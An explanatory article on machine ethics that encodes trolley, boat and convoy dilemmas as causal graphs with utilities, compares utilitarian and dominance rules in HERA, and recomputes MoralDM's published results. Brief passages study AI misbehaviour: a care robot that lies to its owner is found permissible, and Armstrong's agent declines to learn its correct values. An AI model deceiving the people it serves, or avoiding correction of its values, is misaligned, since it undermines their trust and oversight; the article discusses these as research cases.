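# Encoding causes and good or bad outcomes so that a machine can compare actions

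## What has to be encoded: actions, causes, deaths and survivals

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build moral considerations into the behaviour of software and robots. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in 1987. The usual motive for the work is practical. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that machines now do parts of the work of drivers, doctors and soldiers, and so make decisions that people used to make. Some researchers would not let machines make any decision on which there is no moral consensus. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that declining to act is also a moral choice, and that it gives up whatever good the machine could have done.

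In one method, a researcher writes down which actions are open to the agent in a dilemma, which deaths and survivals each action leads to, and how good or bad each of those is. A program then applies a rule to these statements and returns a verdict on each action. Together, the statements are the dilemma's encoding. An option is any action open to the agent, including refraining from acting, and an outcome is a morally significant event or state at the end of a causal chain.

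Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, want a program to work out its verdict from facts about the situation and general moral rules. They object that if the programmer simply stores the right answers, the programmer has done all the moral reasoning, and every new case needs a new program. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that good behaviour does not justify relying on a machine unless it can also explain its decisions, and that the explicit rules behind a verdict provide that explanation. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007), in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, also give a scientific reason for this work, since they expect computer models of moral reasoning to help cognitive scientists find the principles people apply without being able to state them.

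Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a drawback of this approach. People rarely hold their moral knowledge in a structured form, so somebody has to interpret it before a machine can use it, and some of it gets lost or distorted.

### The switch and push cases

The standard test cases come from the trolley problem, a family of dilemmas that grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, also known as the footbridge case, the bystander is instead standing on a bridge over the track beside a large man, and can push him off. The trolley would kill the man, but his body would stop it before it reached the five.

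People answer the switch and push cases differently, although both offer a choice between one death and five. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the push case. More people chose the sacrifice in the switch case than in the push case in all 42 countries, though the percentages varied a good deal. The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the order of the two cases is more trustworthy than the percentages. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found the same order when they asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act.

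The machine ethics literature tends to draw a sharper contrast between the two cases. Berreby and colleagues write that people find throwing the switch admissible and pushing the man impermissible, whereas the website's visitors split almost evenly over the push. The website asked what the bystander should do, not what is permissible, but a program that simply rules out the push still encodes a judgment that people tend towards but do not all share.

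Awad and colleagues name two differences between the cases that could explain the gap. In the push case, the man's death is the means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a by-product. The push also requires physical force against a person, unlike the switch. An encoding of causes and outcomes can represent the first difference directly, but it can represent the second only if someone adds a variable for physical force.

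### The switch case in three layers

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, encode the switch case compactly enough to check by hand. Laid out in layers, with the rule that adds up outcomes, their version looks like this:

```
Options            a1  throw the switch       a2  refrain
Outcomes           c1  the one person dies    c2  the five people die

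Causal layer       c1 := a1
                   c2 := not a1

Evaluative layer   c1  is bad,  -1            not c1  is good,  +1
                   c2  is bad,  -5            not c2  is good,  +5

Comparison rule    An option is permissible if no other option
                   has a higher total.
```

The two lines of the causal layer are structural equations. Each gives the value of one variable, here true or false, from the variables that influence it. The one person dies if the bystander throws the switch, and the five die if the bystander does not. The equations can be drawn as a causal graph, with one arrow from a1 to c1 and another from a1 to c2. The graph cannot contain loops, because the program must compute a variable's causes before the variable itself. It starts from the actions, then computes the outcomes that depend only on them, then the outcomes that depend on those. In a loop,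 each variable would depend on another that had not yet been computed.

In the second equation, the death of the five depends on the absence of a1, not on the presence of a2. Lindner and colleagues give refraining its own variable but attach no consequences to it, so in their model refraining can let harm happen but can never directly cause it. This is a moral position, even though it is part of the layer that looks purely factual.

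Each line of the evaluative layer is an evaluative relation, a statement that marks an outcome as good or bad and gives it a size or a class. In this encoding a person typed them in, with one unit per life, but a program can also look up whether an outcome is good or bad, or derive it from a rule. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes a program, MoralDM, that uses a knowledge base, meaning a store of formal statements from which a program can draw inferences. The store held 1.2 million facts about everyday objects, people and events, and MoralDM uses it to establish that dying is negative and being saved is positive. In the switch case, the plus and minus signs would come from such a store, and the numbers one and five would come from the story. Berreby and colleagues instead derive the signs from a general rule that an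 event is undesirable if it ends a state of affairs to which somebody has a right. The collision on the side track ends the one person's life, to which that person has a right, so the program classes the collision as undesirable.

An encoder can record the size of outcomes without numbers by sorting them into magnitude classes, which are groups of outcomes treated as equally weighty. In the trolley case, if "death of one person" and "death of several people" are separate classes and the second ranks as worse, a rule that compares the worst class on each side favours throwing the switch. If both outcomes are instead put in a single class called "loss of life", the same rule produces a tie and permits either option, even though the case itself is unchanged.

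The comparison rule is an ethical principle, the rule that turns an encoding into a verdict on each option. "Permissible" means only that the principle in use allows the option. To reach a verdict, the program sets the action variables for each option in turn, solves the equations, looks up the values and adds:

| Step | Throw the switch | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Set the action | a1 true | a1 false |
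| Solve c1 := a1 | the one dies | the one lives |
| Solve c2 := not a1 | the five live | the five die |
| Look up the values | −1 and +5 | +1 and −5 |
| Add | 4 | −4 |
| Apply the rule | permissible | not permissible |

If survivals earn no credit, throwing the switch scores −1 and refraining scores −5, so the verdict is the same. If the five people are instead on the side track and the one is on the main track, throwing the switch scores −4 and refraining scores 4. The same rule then gives the opposite verdict, which a stored list of answers could not have done.

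The push case fits the same notation with a longer chain. Let b1 stand for pushing the man:

```
m  := b1         the man dies if pushed
s  := m          the trolley stops if he dies under it
c2 := not s      the five die unless the trolley stops
```

If the man's death is valued at −1, his survival at +1 and the five as before, pushing totals 4 and refraining totals −4. These are the same totals as in the switch case, so a rule that only adds values cannot capture the difference people feel between the two cases. The causal graphs do capture a difference. In the switch case, separate arrows lead from the action to the one death and to the five survivals, while in the push case the only path to the five survivals runs through the man's death. The second equation assumes, without argument, that his death stops the trolley, rather than merely his weight. A principle that takes the path into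 account can therefore permit the switch and forbid the push. The best-known candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm may be a side effect of a proportionate good but not the means to it.

### From logic programs to causal agency models

This line of work starts in 2007 with Pereira and Saptawijaya, who wrote six versions of the trolley problem as logic programs, which are lists of rules of the form "this holds if those hold". In their switch program, the train changes track if the agent throws the switch, and one person dies if the train changes track and a human is on the side track. A constraint then rules out every scenario that contains an intentional killing, and a preference picks the remaining scenario with the fewest deaths. The verdicts agreed with those of most people in earlier psychological studies. In a variation with both a man and a heavy rock within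 reach on the bridge, the preferred action was to shove the rock.

The constraint's weak point is how it identifies an intentional killing. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the label into the rules, with one code for an ending that involves intentional killing and another for an ending that does not. Berreby and colleagues objected that the conditions of the push rule include a human, a stopped train and a death, but nothing that shows anybody intended anything. The rules supply the morally decisive fact, which the program should infer. This objection seems right, and it is fair to check any encoding for statements that already contain the answer.

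MoralDM followed in 2008. It semi-automatically translated dilemmas written in simplified English into formal statements and compared outcomes by order of magnitude.

Berreby and colleagues published their own alternative in 2015. They built a model of the world without ethics and added the moral rules on top. The model uses the event calculus, a logic that tracks which events start and end which facts over time. The same description of the tracks, the bridge and the people covers both the switch and the push. The program's input includes the positions of the train and the people and rules for how trains move and collide, but no statement that throwing the switch kills anyone. The program derives that if the agent throws the switch at time 0, the train enters the side track, advances one section at a time and hits the one person at time 4. It also derives that throwing the switch prevented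 the collision with the five.

The model runs in answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which each solution is a consistent set of statements. The rules require the agent to pick the switch or the push, and a constraint rules out any solution that contains an impermissible action. In the only remaining solution, the agent throws the switch. Doing nothing was not an option in that run, so the result ranks the two interventions but leaves open whether the agent may stand by.

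The equations for the switch case above come from the causal agency models that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2017. Earlier work aimed to get one principle right, whereas these models were meant for applying several principles to the same encoding, so that a robot can report where the principles disagree.

These projects are a small part of machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. Four of the entries belong to the projects just described (for Berreby's group they classify a later paper, from 2017), and the two other systems they list under event calculus bring the number to six. The count is rough, because they kept only one paper per author where several described similar systems, and the newest machines they classify date from 2018. Logical reasoning of some kind was the most common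 technique in their sample, but most of it has little to do with graphs of deaths and survivals. The overview by Dyoub and colleagues describes other uses of logic, such as attempts to formalise Kant's categorical imperative and programs that learn from examples which duty should give way to which.

Evaluation is limited across the field, including in this family. More than half of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed offered only an informal evaluation or none. Of the four systems in this family, they credit only MoralDM with a test against ordinary people's answers. They classify the other three under example scenarios, results that look reasonable on their face, and no evaluation.

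Almost every line of the switch encoding is open to dispute. Some researchers keep the total as the comparison rule. Others permit any option that no alternative beats in every respect, or rank outcomes in classes so that no number of small harms adds up to a death. Those who think the push is worse than the switch want a rule that depends on the causal path leading to a death. Other researchers distrust general rules and would compare a new dilemma with cases people have already judged, while some philosophers would start from duties and reasons and consider outcomes later, if at all. The graph is as open to dispute as the rule. It is unclear when an equation such as c2 := not a1 should count as causing a death, how much of the verdict the person writing the equations has already decided, and how closely the verdicts match what people think. A person or program also has to write the graph,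 for situations far more complicated than one switch and six people.

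## Comparing actions by total outcomes or by dominance

Consequentialists hold that an action is right or wrong only because of its outcomes. For them, a causal graph with a number on each outcome contains everything a program needs to compare actions. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, uses the adding rule from the switch case and counts the good of everyone affected.

Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues explain in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* that the rule draws no distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and ignores what the agent causes or intends. These omissions are deliberate. The arrows in the graph affect the verdict only by determining which outcomes hold under each option.

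### The causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues define a causal agency model by six parts, (A, C, F, I, u, W), but a utilitarian does not need all of them.

| Part | What it contains | In the switch case |
|---|---|---|
| A, actions | true-or-false variables that the agent controls | a1 (throw the switch), a2 (refrain) |
| C, consequences | true-or-false variables that depend on the actions | c1 (the one dies), c2 (the five die) |
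| F, structural equations | one formula for each consequence | c1 := a1, c2 := not a1 |
| I, intentions | for each action, the set of things the agent intends by it | for a1: a1 itself and not c2 |
| u, utilities | a whole number for each action and consequence | −1 and −5 for the deaths, +1 and +5 for the survivals |
| W, options | settings of the action variables, with exactly one action true in each | a1 true and a2 false, or the reverse |

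The earlier layout of the switch case left out intentions. An action's set of intentions must include the action itself, cannot contain both an event and its opposite, and can contain only consequences that the action influences. A bystander who throws the switch intends to throw it and intends the five to live. The bystander foresees the death on the side track, but it is not in the set. The person who writes the model decides which intentions to include. Neither rule in this section uses them, but the doctrine of double effect, another formula in the same system, does.

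An encoder can also assign a number to an action, for instance to mark lying as bad in itself. The utilitarian formula adds up only the consequences, so this number doesn't affect the total.

### What the total measures

Write U(w) for the sum of the utilities of all consequences that hold under option w, counting "the five do not die" as a consequence too. The utilitarian principle is then:

```
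w is permissible   if and only if   U(w) ≥ U(v) for every option v
```

If several options tie for the highest total, the principle permits all of them. In the switch case the totals are 4 and −4, so the bystander must throw the switch.

These totals look more informative than they are. Suppose N people are at risk and D of them die under some option. With one unit per life, the survivors contribute N − D and the dead subtract D:

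```
U = (N − D) − D = N − 2D
```

In the switch case N is 6, so the total is 6 − 2 = 4 for one death and 6 − 10 = −4 for five. N is the same under every option, so when survival and death have equal and opposite utilities, the option with the fewest deaths always has the highest total.

The choice of numbers matters more when the outcomes differ in kind. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot whose elderly owner, Mr. Smith, will not exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, and he starts exercising and becomes healthy. With −1 for his false belief, +5 for good health and −5 for poor health, lying totals 4 and refraining −5, so the robot must lie. Counting deaths could not settle this case, so somebody had to decide that a false belief counts a fifth as much as Mr. Smith's health.

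A total also depends on whether the program uses the agent's beliefs or the facts. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) applies the adding rule to a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which interrogators ask a prisoner, Pablo, where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. A killing counts −4 and a lesser harm −3. If Pablo names the cemetery, he expects the search to fail and the interrogators to punish him, for a total of −3. In fact, they find and kill Ramon, for a total of −4. If Pablo names the family's house, he expects a total of −4, but the true total is −3.

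Icard and colleagues therefore run the rule twice, once on Pablo's beliefs and once on the facts. On his beliefs, the only permissible choice is to send the interrogators to distant Madrid and escape while they look, because he expects this to harm nobody. A program that has to act can use only the version based on beliefs, since it has no separate access to the facts.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, think we should trust totals less when a machine has little time to compute. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. It hurriedly forecasts that the blockade will last, in which case the insulin would save more lives. A longer analysis would have shown that the blockade was about to end. A rule that sends the robot to anyone in immediate danger would have it save the patient under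 either forecast. Szabo and Modgil propose giving the utilitarian score less weight only for actions whose consequences the machine cannot predict reliably, which means the graph and its numbers are no longer enough to compare actions.

### Dominance and the boat case

The other rule that looks only at outcomes comes from economics and does no adding. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If good(w) is the set of good outcomes under option w and bad(w) the set of bad ones, the definition by Lindner and colleagues comes to this:

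```
w dominates v   if and only if

   1. every outcome in good(v) is also in good(w)
   2. every outcome in bad(w) is also in bad(v)
   3. good(w) contains something that good(v) lacks,
      or bad(v) contains something that bad(w) lacks
```

The Pareto principle permits every option that no other option dominates. Kuhnert and colleagues present it as a minimum requirement of moral rationality, since nobody has a reason to pick an option that is worse than another in some respects and better in none.

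In the boat case, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard. If the crew throws the heaviest passenger into the sea, he dies and the other three live. If not, the boat goes down and all four drown. The model needs a third consequence, because he has two ways to die:

```
a1  throw the heaviest passenger overboard      a2  refrain

c1 := not a1        the boat sinks unless he goes overboard
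c2 := a1 or c1      he dies if thrown or if the boat sinks
c3 := c1            the other three die if the boat sinks

c2  -1     not c2  +1          c3  -3     not c3  +3
```

Solving the equations for each option gives:

| | Throw him overboard | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| c1, the boat sinks | false | true |
| c2, the heaviest passenger dies | true | true |
| c3, the other three die | false | true |
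| Good outcomes | the three live | none |
| Bad outcomes | he dies | he dies, the three die |
| Total | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |

Refraining has no good outcomes, so throwing him overboard cannot lack any of them. The one bad outcome of throwing him overboard, his death, also happens if the crew refrains. And throwing him overboard saves three people whom refraining does not. All three conditions hold, so the Pareto principle permits throwing him overboard and forbids refraining. (Whether throwing him overboard counts as causing his death is a puzzle about causation, but neither rule depends on the answer.)

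In the switch case, the one good outcome of refraining is that the person on the side track lives, and the one good outcome of throwing the switch is that the five live. Each option prevents the other's good outcome, so neither dominates and the principle permits both. Kuhnert and colleagues attribute the difference between the boat and switch cases to who the victims are. In the boat, the person who dies if the crew acts is one of the four who die if it does not, whereas on the tracks the two groups of victims don't overlap.

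The Pareto principle uses the sign of each utility and ignores its size, so it would still permit the bystander to refrain if a million people stood on the main track. A single loss, however small, can also prevent an action from dominating. If someone added to the boat case a small bad outcome that occurs only when the crew acts, such as lasting guilt, throwing the passenger overboard would no longer dominate, and the principle would permit the crew to let all four drown.

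The Pareto principle permits every action that the utilitarian principle permits. If another option dominated the one with the highest total, it would have all the same good outcomes, no additional bad ones, and at least one improvement, so its total would be even higher, which is impossible. The Pareto principle also permits some actions that the utilitarian principle does not, such as refraining in the switch case.

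### Running several principles on one model

Lindner and colleagues do not choose between these rules. Their software library, HERA (short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents), applies several principles to the same model. These are the verdicts of the two rules on their three cases:

| Case | Option | Utilitarian principle | Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | throw the switch | permissible | permissible |
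| | refrain | forbidden | permissible |
| Boat | throw him overboard | permissible | permissible |
| | refrain | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lie to Mr. Smith | lie | permissible | permissible |
| | refrain | forbidden | permissible |

They give three reasons for this design. More people are likely to accept an action that passes under several principles. When the principles disagree, the robot can show uncertainty, hesitate and ask a human what is right. And a designer can give different robots different moral characters. They also cite an experiment by Kuhnert and colleagues in which people found a dilemma harder when these two rules disagreed about it.

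The argument from wide acceptance does not work for the utilitarian and Pareto principles. The Pareto principle permits everything the utilitarian principle permits, so it adds no support to a utilitarian verdict. An independent check requires a rule that can forbid the option with the highest total, as the doctrine of double effect does in the lying case.

HERA has no formula for settling disagreements between principles. The program takes one model and one principle at a time and returns a verdict, along with the conditions that the action met or violated. IMMANUEL, the robot on which Lindner and colleagues run the software, turns this into a spoken sentence that names the principle and the reason. This suits their use of the robot, which is to discuss dilemmas with people. A robot that had to act without consulting anyone would need a further rule for choosing among the principles. *Landscape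 of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) counts HERA's flexibility as an advantage over other attempts, but raises the concern that a human has to build the causal models in advance and the machine cannot revise them as circumstances change.

### Uncertain values: cake or death

So far, the program has been told what is good and what is bad. Lindner and colleagues relax this assumption with an example from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). An agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and does not know which is morally good.

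Armstrong's concern was whether such an agent would choose to learn which values are correct. The agent gives cake and death equal probability of being the correct thing to value, and it can ask before acting. Under a common but faulty formula, it scores future actions by its current values, which give cake and death half weight each. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it has an equal chance of producing one cake, worth 0.5, or three deaths, worth 1.5, which averages 1. So it does not ask. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) avoids this by treating the correct values as a fixed but hidden fact. Learning then changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. With the same numbers, asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 1.5 for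 not asking.

Lindner and colleagues leave out planning and track only the robot's beliefs. They write four causal agency models, one for each combination of cake and deaths being good or bad. The cake counts for 1 unit, whether good or bad, and the deaths count for 3. Each model starts with probability 0.25. The robot then watches people praise or sanction things. It assumes that people praise a thing with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and sanction it with probability 0.2 if it is good and 0.8 if it is bad.

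First the robot sees someone praise a cake. It multiplies the probability of each model in which cake is good by 0.8, giving 0.20, and of each model in which cake is bad by 0.2, giving 0.05. The four products add up to 0.5, so the robot divides each by 0.5 to get the new probabilities, 0.40 and 0.10. Then the robot sees someone sanction a death and repeats the calculation.

| | Both bad | Only cake good | Only deaths good | Both good |
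|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After sanction for a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Utilitarian principle permits | baking | baking | killing | killing |
| Pareto principle permits | both acts | baking | killing | both acts |

The utilitarian principle permits baking even in models where cake is bad, because baking then causes a loss of 1 and the only other option, killing, causes a loss of 3. The robot's degree of belief that an act is permissible is the combined probability of the models in which the principle permits it.

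| Belief that the act is permissible | At the start | After the praise | After the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking, utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Killing, utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Baking, Pareto | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Killing, Pareto | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The praise does not change the utilitarian beliefs. The robot has learned that cake is good, but it has learned nothing yet about killing, which might be better still, so it cannot conclude that baking is permissible. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether utilitarian people also find the first observation less informative.

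Belief in permissibility is an odd guide to action, though, because it ignores how good or bad the outcomes would be. After the praise, the expected value of baking is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while that of killing is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. A robot that weighted values by their probability would already bake the cake, while one that followed utilitarian permissibility would still be undecided. Szabo and Modgil use this kind of weighting to handle uncertainty about which ethical theory to use. They multiply each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory and add the results.

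### The case for totals and the objection to them

Totals are simple, which matters because more complicated rules can fail in ways their developers don't foresee. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that had to evacuate people from a fire in the dark. Their model gave −1 for having the lights on, because of the electricity, and +10 for people being safe. Under the doctrine of double effect, the house did not evacuate people, because the doctrine forbids bad means and the lights were both a bad outcome and the means by which people could see their way out. The developers had not foreseen this, and they doubt that ordinary users asked to approve the model would have noticed the problem. Using totals, the house would have switched on the lights and evacuated people, since that scores −1 + 10 = 9 and no other option scores above zero.

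Totals also rank every pair of options and never rank three options in a circle, whereas the Pareto principle often cannot rank two options. The philosopher Iwao Hirose has argued that someone who starts from dominance should end up counting lives. Lee's *Against Hirose's Argument for Saving the Greater Number* sets out the argument's two premises: an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who the people are.

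In the switch case, only the person on the side track survives if the bystander refrains. The argument compares this with an imagined outcome in which only one of the five survives, which would be equally good because only the survivor's identity differs. Throwing the switch is better than the imagined outcome because it saves that same survivor and the other four, while the person on the side track dies in both. Throwing the switch is therefore also better than refraining, and the argument reaches this conclusion without adding anything up. Lee accepts that the method establishes the step Hirose needs but denies that Hirose has given a reason to adopt the method. A critic can also grant that five survivors are the better outcome but deny that the bystander may kill to bring it about.

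The strongest practical argument for comparing totals is that they are easy to audit. Anyone can re-add the short list of numbers behind a utilitarian verdict and point to an entry they reject. Rules with more conditions take more work to explain. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney wrote a program that finds the smallest set of facts sufficient for a HERA verdict. For a simple trolley case with one person on each track, the program explained a verdict very quickly under a rule against causing harm, but needed several minutes under the doctrine of double effect.

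When a rule ranks the options, a programmer can verify that the machine never picks an option when a better one is available. Dennis and Fisher checked this for a robot that ranked its tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They searched every pattern of preferences among two or three tasks and confirmed that the robot broke a lower law only when every alternative broke a higher one. The same kind of check would work for a program that compares totals. It would establish that the program applies its ranking correctly, but not that the numbers it adds up are well chosen.

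The standard objection to comparing totals is that they leave out who is harmed and how. It makes sense to put up with the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person benefits. *Separateness of persons* explains that utilitarians extend this reasoning across different people, and that critics say this neglects the boundaries between individuals. The person on the side track gets nothing in return for dying. Lindner and colleagues concede a version of this point about their own models, which contain only events and no people, so a program cannot tell whether someone who loses from an action is also compensated by it.

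Utilitarians reply that saving the five can outweigh the one death even if, as *equal vs identical value* (2009) says they can accept, that death is a real loss which nothing makes up for. The philosopher R. M. Hare, quoted in *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), went further and argued that equal concern for everyone simply means giving equal weight to everyone's interests. An encoder can partly reflect the separateness of these lives by writing six variables, one for each person on the tracks, instead of one variable for "the five". This doesn't change the totals. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) went beyond this by adding named people to HERA, so that the program can check whether an action treats a particular person as a means.

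This reply handles differences in who is harmed better than differences in how they are harmed. The push and the switch have the same totals, so a utilitarian has to say either that they are morally alike or that the push has a further bad outcome which the encoder left out. Many utilitarians accept the first. The second requires a number for how bad it is to use a person as a means. Pushing the man scores 4 and refraining scores −4, a gap of 8, so a penalty of 9 would forbid the push. With ten people on the track the gap grows to 18 and the same penalty is too small, and any fixed penalty will be outweighed if enough lives are at stake.

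*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) raises another possibility, that an action is ethical only if it has the highest total and also meets other conditions. In the push case, refraining is impermissible because it has a lower total, so if another condition forbids the push, the bystander has no permissible option.

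## Sorting outcomes into classes of magnitude

A fixed penalty for killing is outweighed once enough lives are at stake, because the penalty and the lives are measured on the same scale. Some researchers therefore group outcomes into classes of magnitude and compare the classes instead of exact numbers. If 100 deaths and 110 deaths belong to the same class, neither counts as worse. The ranking of classes can also have lexical priority, which means that no amount of a lower class outweighs anything in a higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word that starts with A precedes every word that starts with B.

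One reason for using classes is that people seem to think this way. Psychologists have found that many people hold protected values, also called sacred values, such as not killing, which they refuse to trade off against other goods. When such a value is at stake, people focus more on what they would be doing than on how many others it would affect.

Exact numbers are also hard to obtain. In *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014) point out that many applications have no numerical data, and that there is little point in demanding precise evaluations from users who cannot give them. With classes, whoever encodes the care robot's lie to Mr. Smith only has to decide that his health matters more than a false belief.

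### How MoralDM compares two options

MoralDM applies this idea to protected values. Its developers' main example comes from a 1999 study by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. A convoy of trucks is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended to leave the convoy on its route.

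The program stores the case as statements in the vocabulary of its knowledge base, ResearchCyc. Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, a doctoral dissertation, prints these statements and the facts the program looks up. In simplified form they come to this:

```
choice       order the convoy to the second camp
choice       do nothing

causes       do nothing   ->  1,000 people die
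causes       the order    ->  the 1,000 are saved
causes       the order    ->  100 people die

negative     dying, starvation, extinction, deforestation,
             layoffs, harm to an agent
protected    people: dying       species: extinction
             forests: clearing   factory workers: layoffs
```

The program looks up whether each type of event is positive or negative, and counts preventing a negative event as positive. It then adds the number of people affected by each positive consequence and subtracts the number affected by each negative one. The order scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −1,000 + 100 = −900.

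Up to this point MoralDM works like any program that compares totals. The difference is in the next step, where it asks how far apart the two utilities are. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, compare this kind of reasoning to a coarse balance, which can weigh things with more or less precision. They simplify a system by the computer scientist Philippe Dague to three relations between two utilities A and B, where the bars mean that minus signs are ignored:

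```
almost equal                |A − B| ≤ k × the larger of |A| and |B|
greater than                |A| ≤ k × |B|
orders of magnitude apart   |A − B| > k × the larger of |A| and |B|
```

The parameter k lies between 0 and 1 and sets the precision of the balance. The amounts 100 and 1,000, for example, differ by 900. If k is 0.95, the limit on the difference is 950, so they count as almost equal. If k is 0.5, the limit is 500, so they count as orders of magnitude apart. A higher k makes the program less sensitive to numerical differences.

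MoralDM computes k afresh for each dilemma, from the two utilities a and b, and then moves it up or down by a step:

```
k starts at    1 − |a / b|

step           k / (1 − k)    if k is below 1/2
               (1 − k) / k    if k is 1/2 or more
```

If the decision involves a protected value, the program adds the step to k. If not, it subtracts the step.

The causal structure of the case can also change k. *MoralDM*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, uses a scenario from another psychological study. A bomb threatens nine restaurant guests, and someone can either throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. People are more willing to throw the bomb, so they respond more to the numbers when the action redirects the threat than when it moves a victim. k should therefore be lower when the action redirects the threat, as it is in the dissertation.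 The three earlier papers on MoralDM do the reverse. Those papers also disagree with one another about indirect harm, which raises sensitivity to numbers in the paper by Dehghani and colleagues on integrated reasoning and lowers it in the other two. These differences do not affect the convoy case, because the developers treat both options as having the same causal structure.

The program then picks one of three methods. Deontological here means that the choice depends on a duty and not on the total.

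| Protected value at stake | Relation between the utilities | Method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | any | utilitarian | the higher utility |
| Yes | not orders of magnitude apart | pure-deontological | the option that does not violate the value |
| Yes | orders of magnitude apart | utilitarian-deontological | the higher utility |

The second method needs a closer look, because in the convoy case people die under both options. The rule printed in the dissertation settles this by returning inaction. Another case that Dehghani describes concerns moving government support from a plant with 50 workers to one with 500. The program recorded that a protected value was at stake in both options, and it chose to do nothing. So the method is really a preference for not acting, and it applies to layoffs as much as to deaths. (A second module, which compares the dilemma with cases already solved,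 can also supply the decision.)

### Recomputing the convoy case

In the published example, k starts at 0 and the step is 1. Because causing a death violates a protected value, the program raises k to 1, classes the utilities 900 and −900 as almost equal, and leaves the convoy on its route. Without a protected value, k would have stayed at 0 and the utilities would have been orders of magnitude apart.

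The printed rules do not give this result. The two utilities differ by 1,800, but even with k at its maximum of 1, the rule allows a difference of only 900, the larger of their absolute values. A positive and a negative number always differ by more than the larger of their absolute values, so no permitted k can make them almost equal. The convoy's utilities are therefore orders of magnitude apart, so the third method applies and sends the convoy to the second camp. The step is also wrong, because the example uses 1 where the formula at k = 0 gives 0 / (1 − 0) = 0.

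This occurs in more than one paper. The integrated-reasoning paper and the order-of-magnitude paper both contain the example with the same figures, and the dissertation repeats it unchanged. The third paper, by Dehghani and colleagues, uses a different dilemma, in which money that saves 50 lives a year from traffic accidents could save 200 in another area. The utilities are 150 and −150, and the program again finds them almost equal.

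The scoring itself causes a further problem. Suppose one option saves x people but y others die, and the other option does the reverse. The utilities are x − y and y − x, which are always the same size with opposite signs, like the 4 and −4 of the switch case. The ratio |a / b| should measure how much is at stake between the options, but it is always 1, so k always starts at 0, whether the second camp holds a thousand people or a million.

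The rules printed in the dissertation's appendix may explain this. They compare the lives lost with the lives saved within a single option, so for the order they compare −100 with 1,000. The table shows the result of each way of reading the numbers.

| Numbers compared | k at the start | Step | With a protected value | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and −900 | 0 | 0 | orders apart | orders apart |
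| 900 and 900, signs dropped | 0 | 0 | almost equal | almost equal |
| −100 and 1,000 | 0.9 | 1/9 | orders apart | orders apart |
| 100 and 1,000, signs dropped | 0.9 | 1/9 | almost equal | orders apart |
| *Published result* | *0* | *1* | *almost equal* | *orders apart* |

Only the fourth reading reproduces both published relations. In that reading, k starts at 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9. Adding the step gives a limit of about 1,011, and the difference of 900 falls within it. Subtracting the step gives a limit of about 789, which 900 exceeds.

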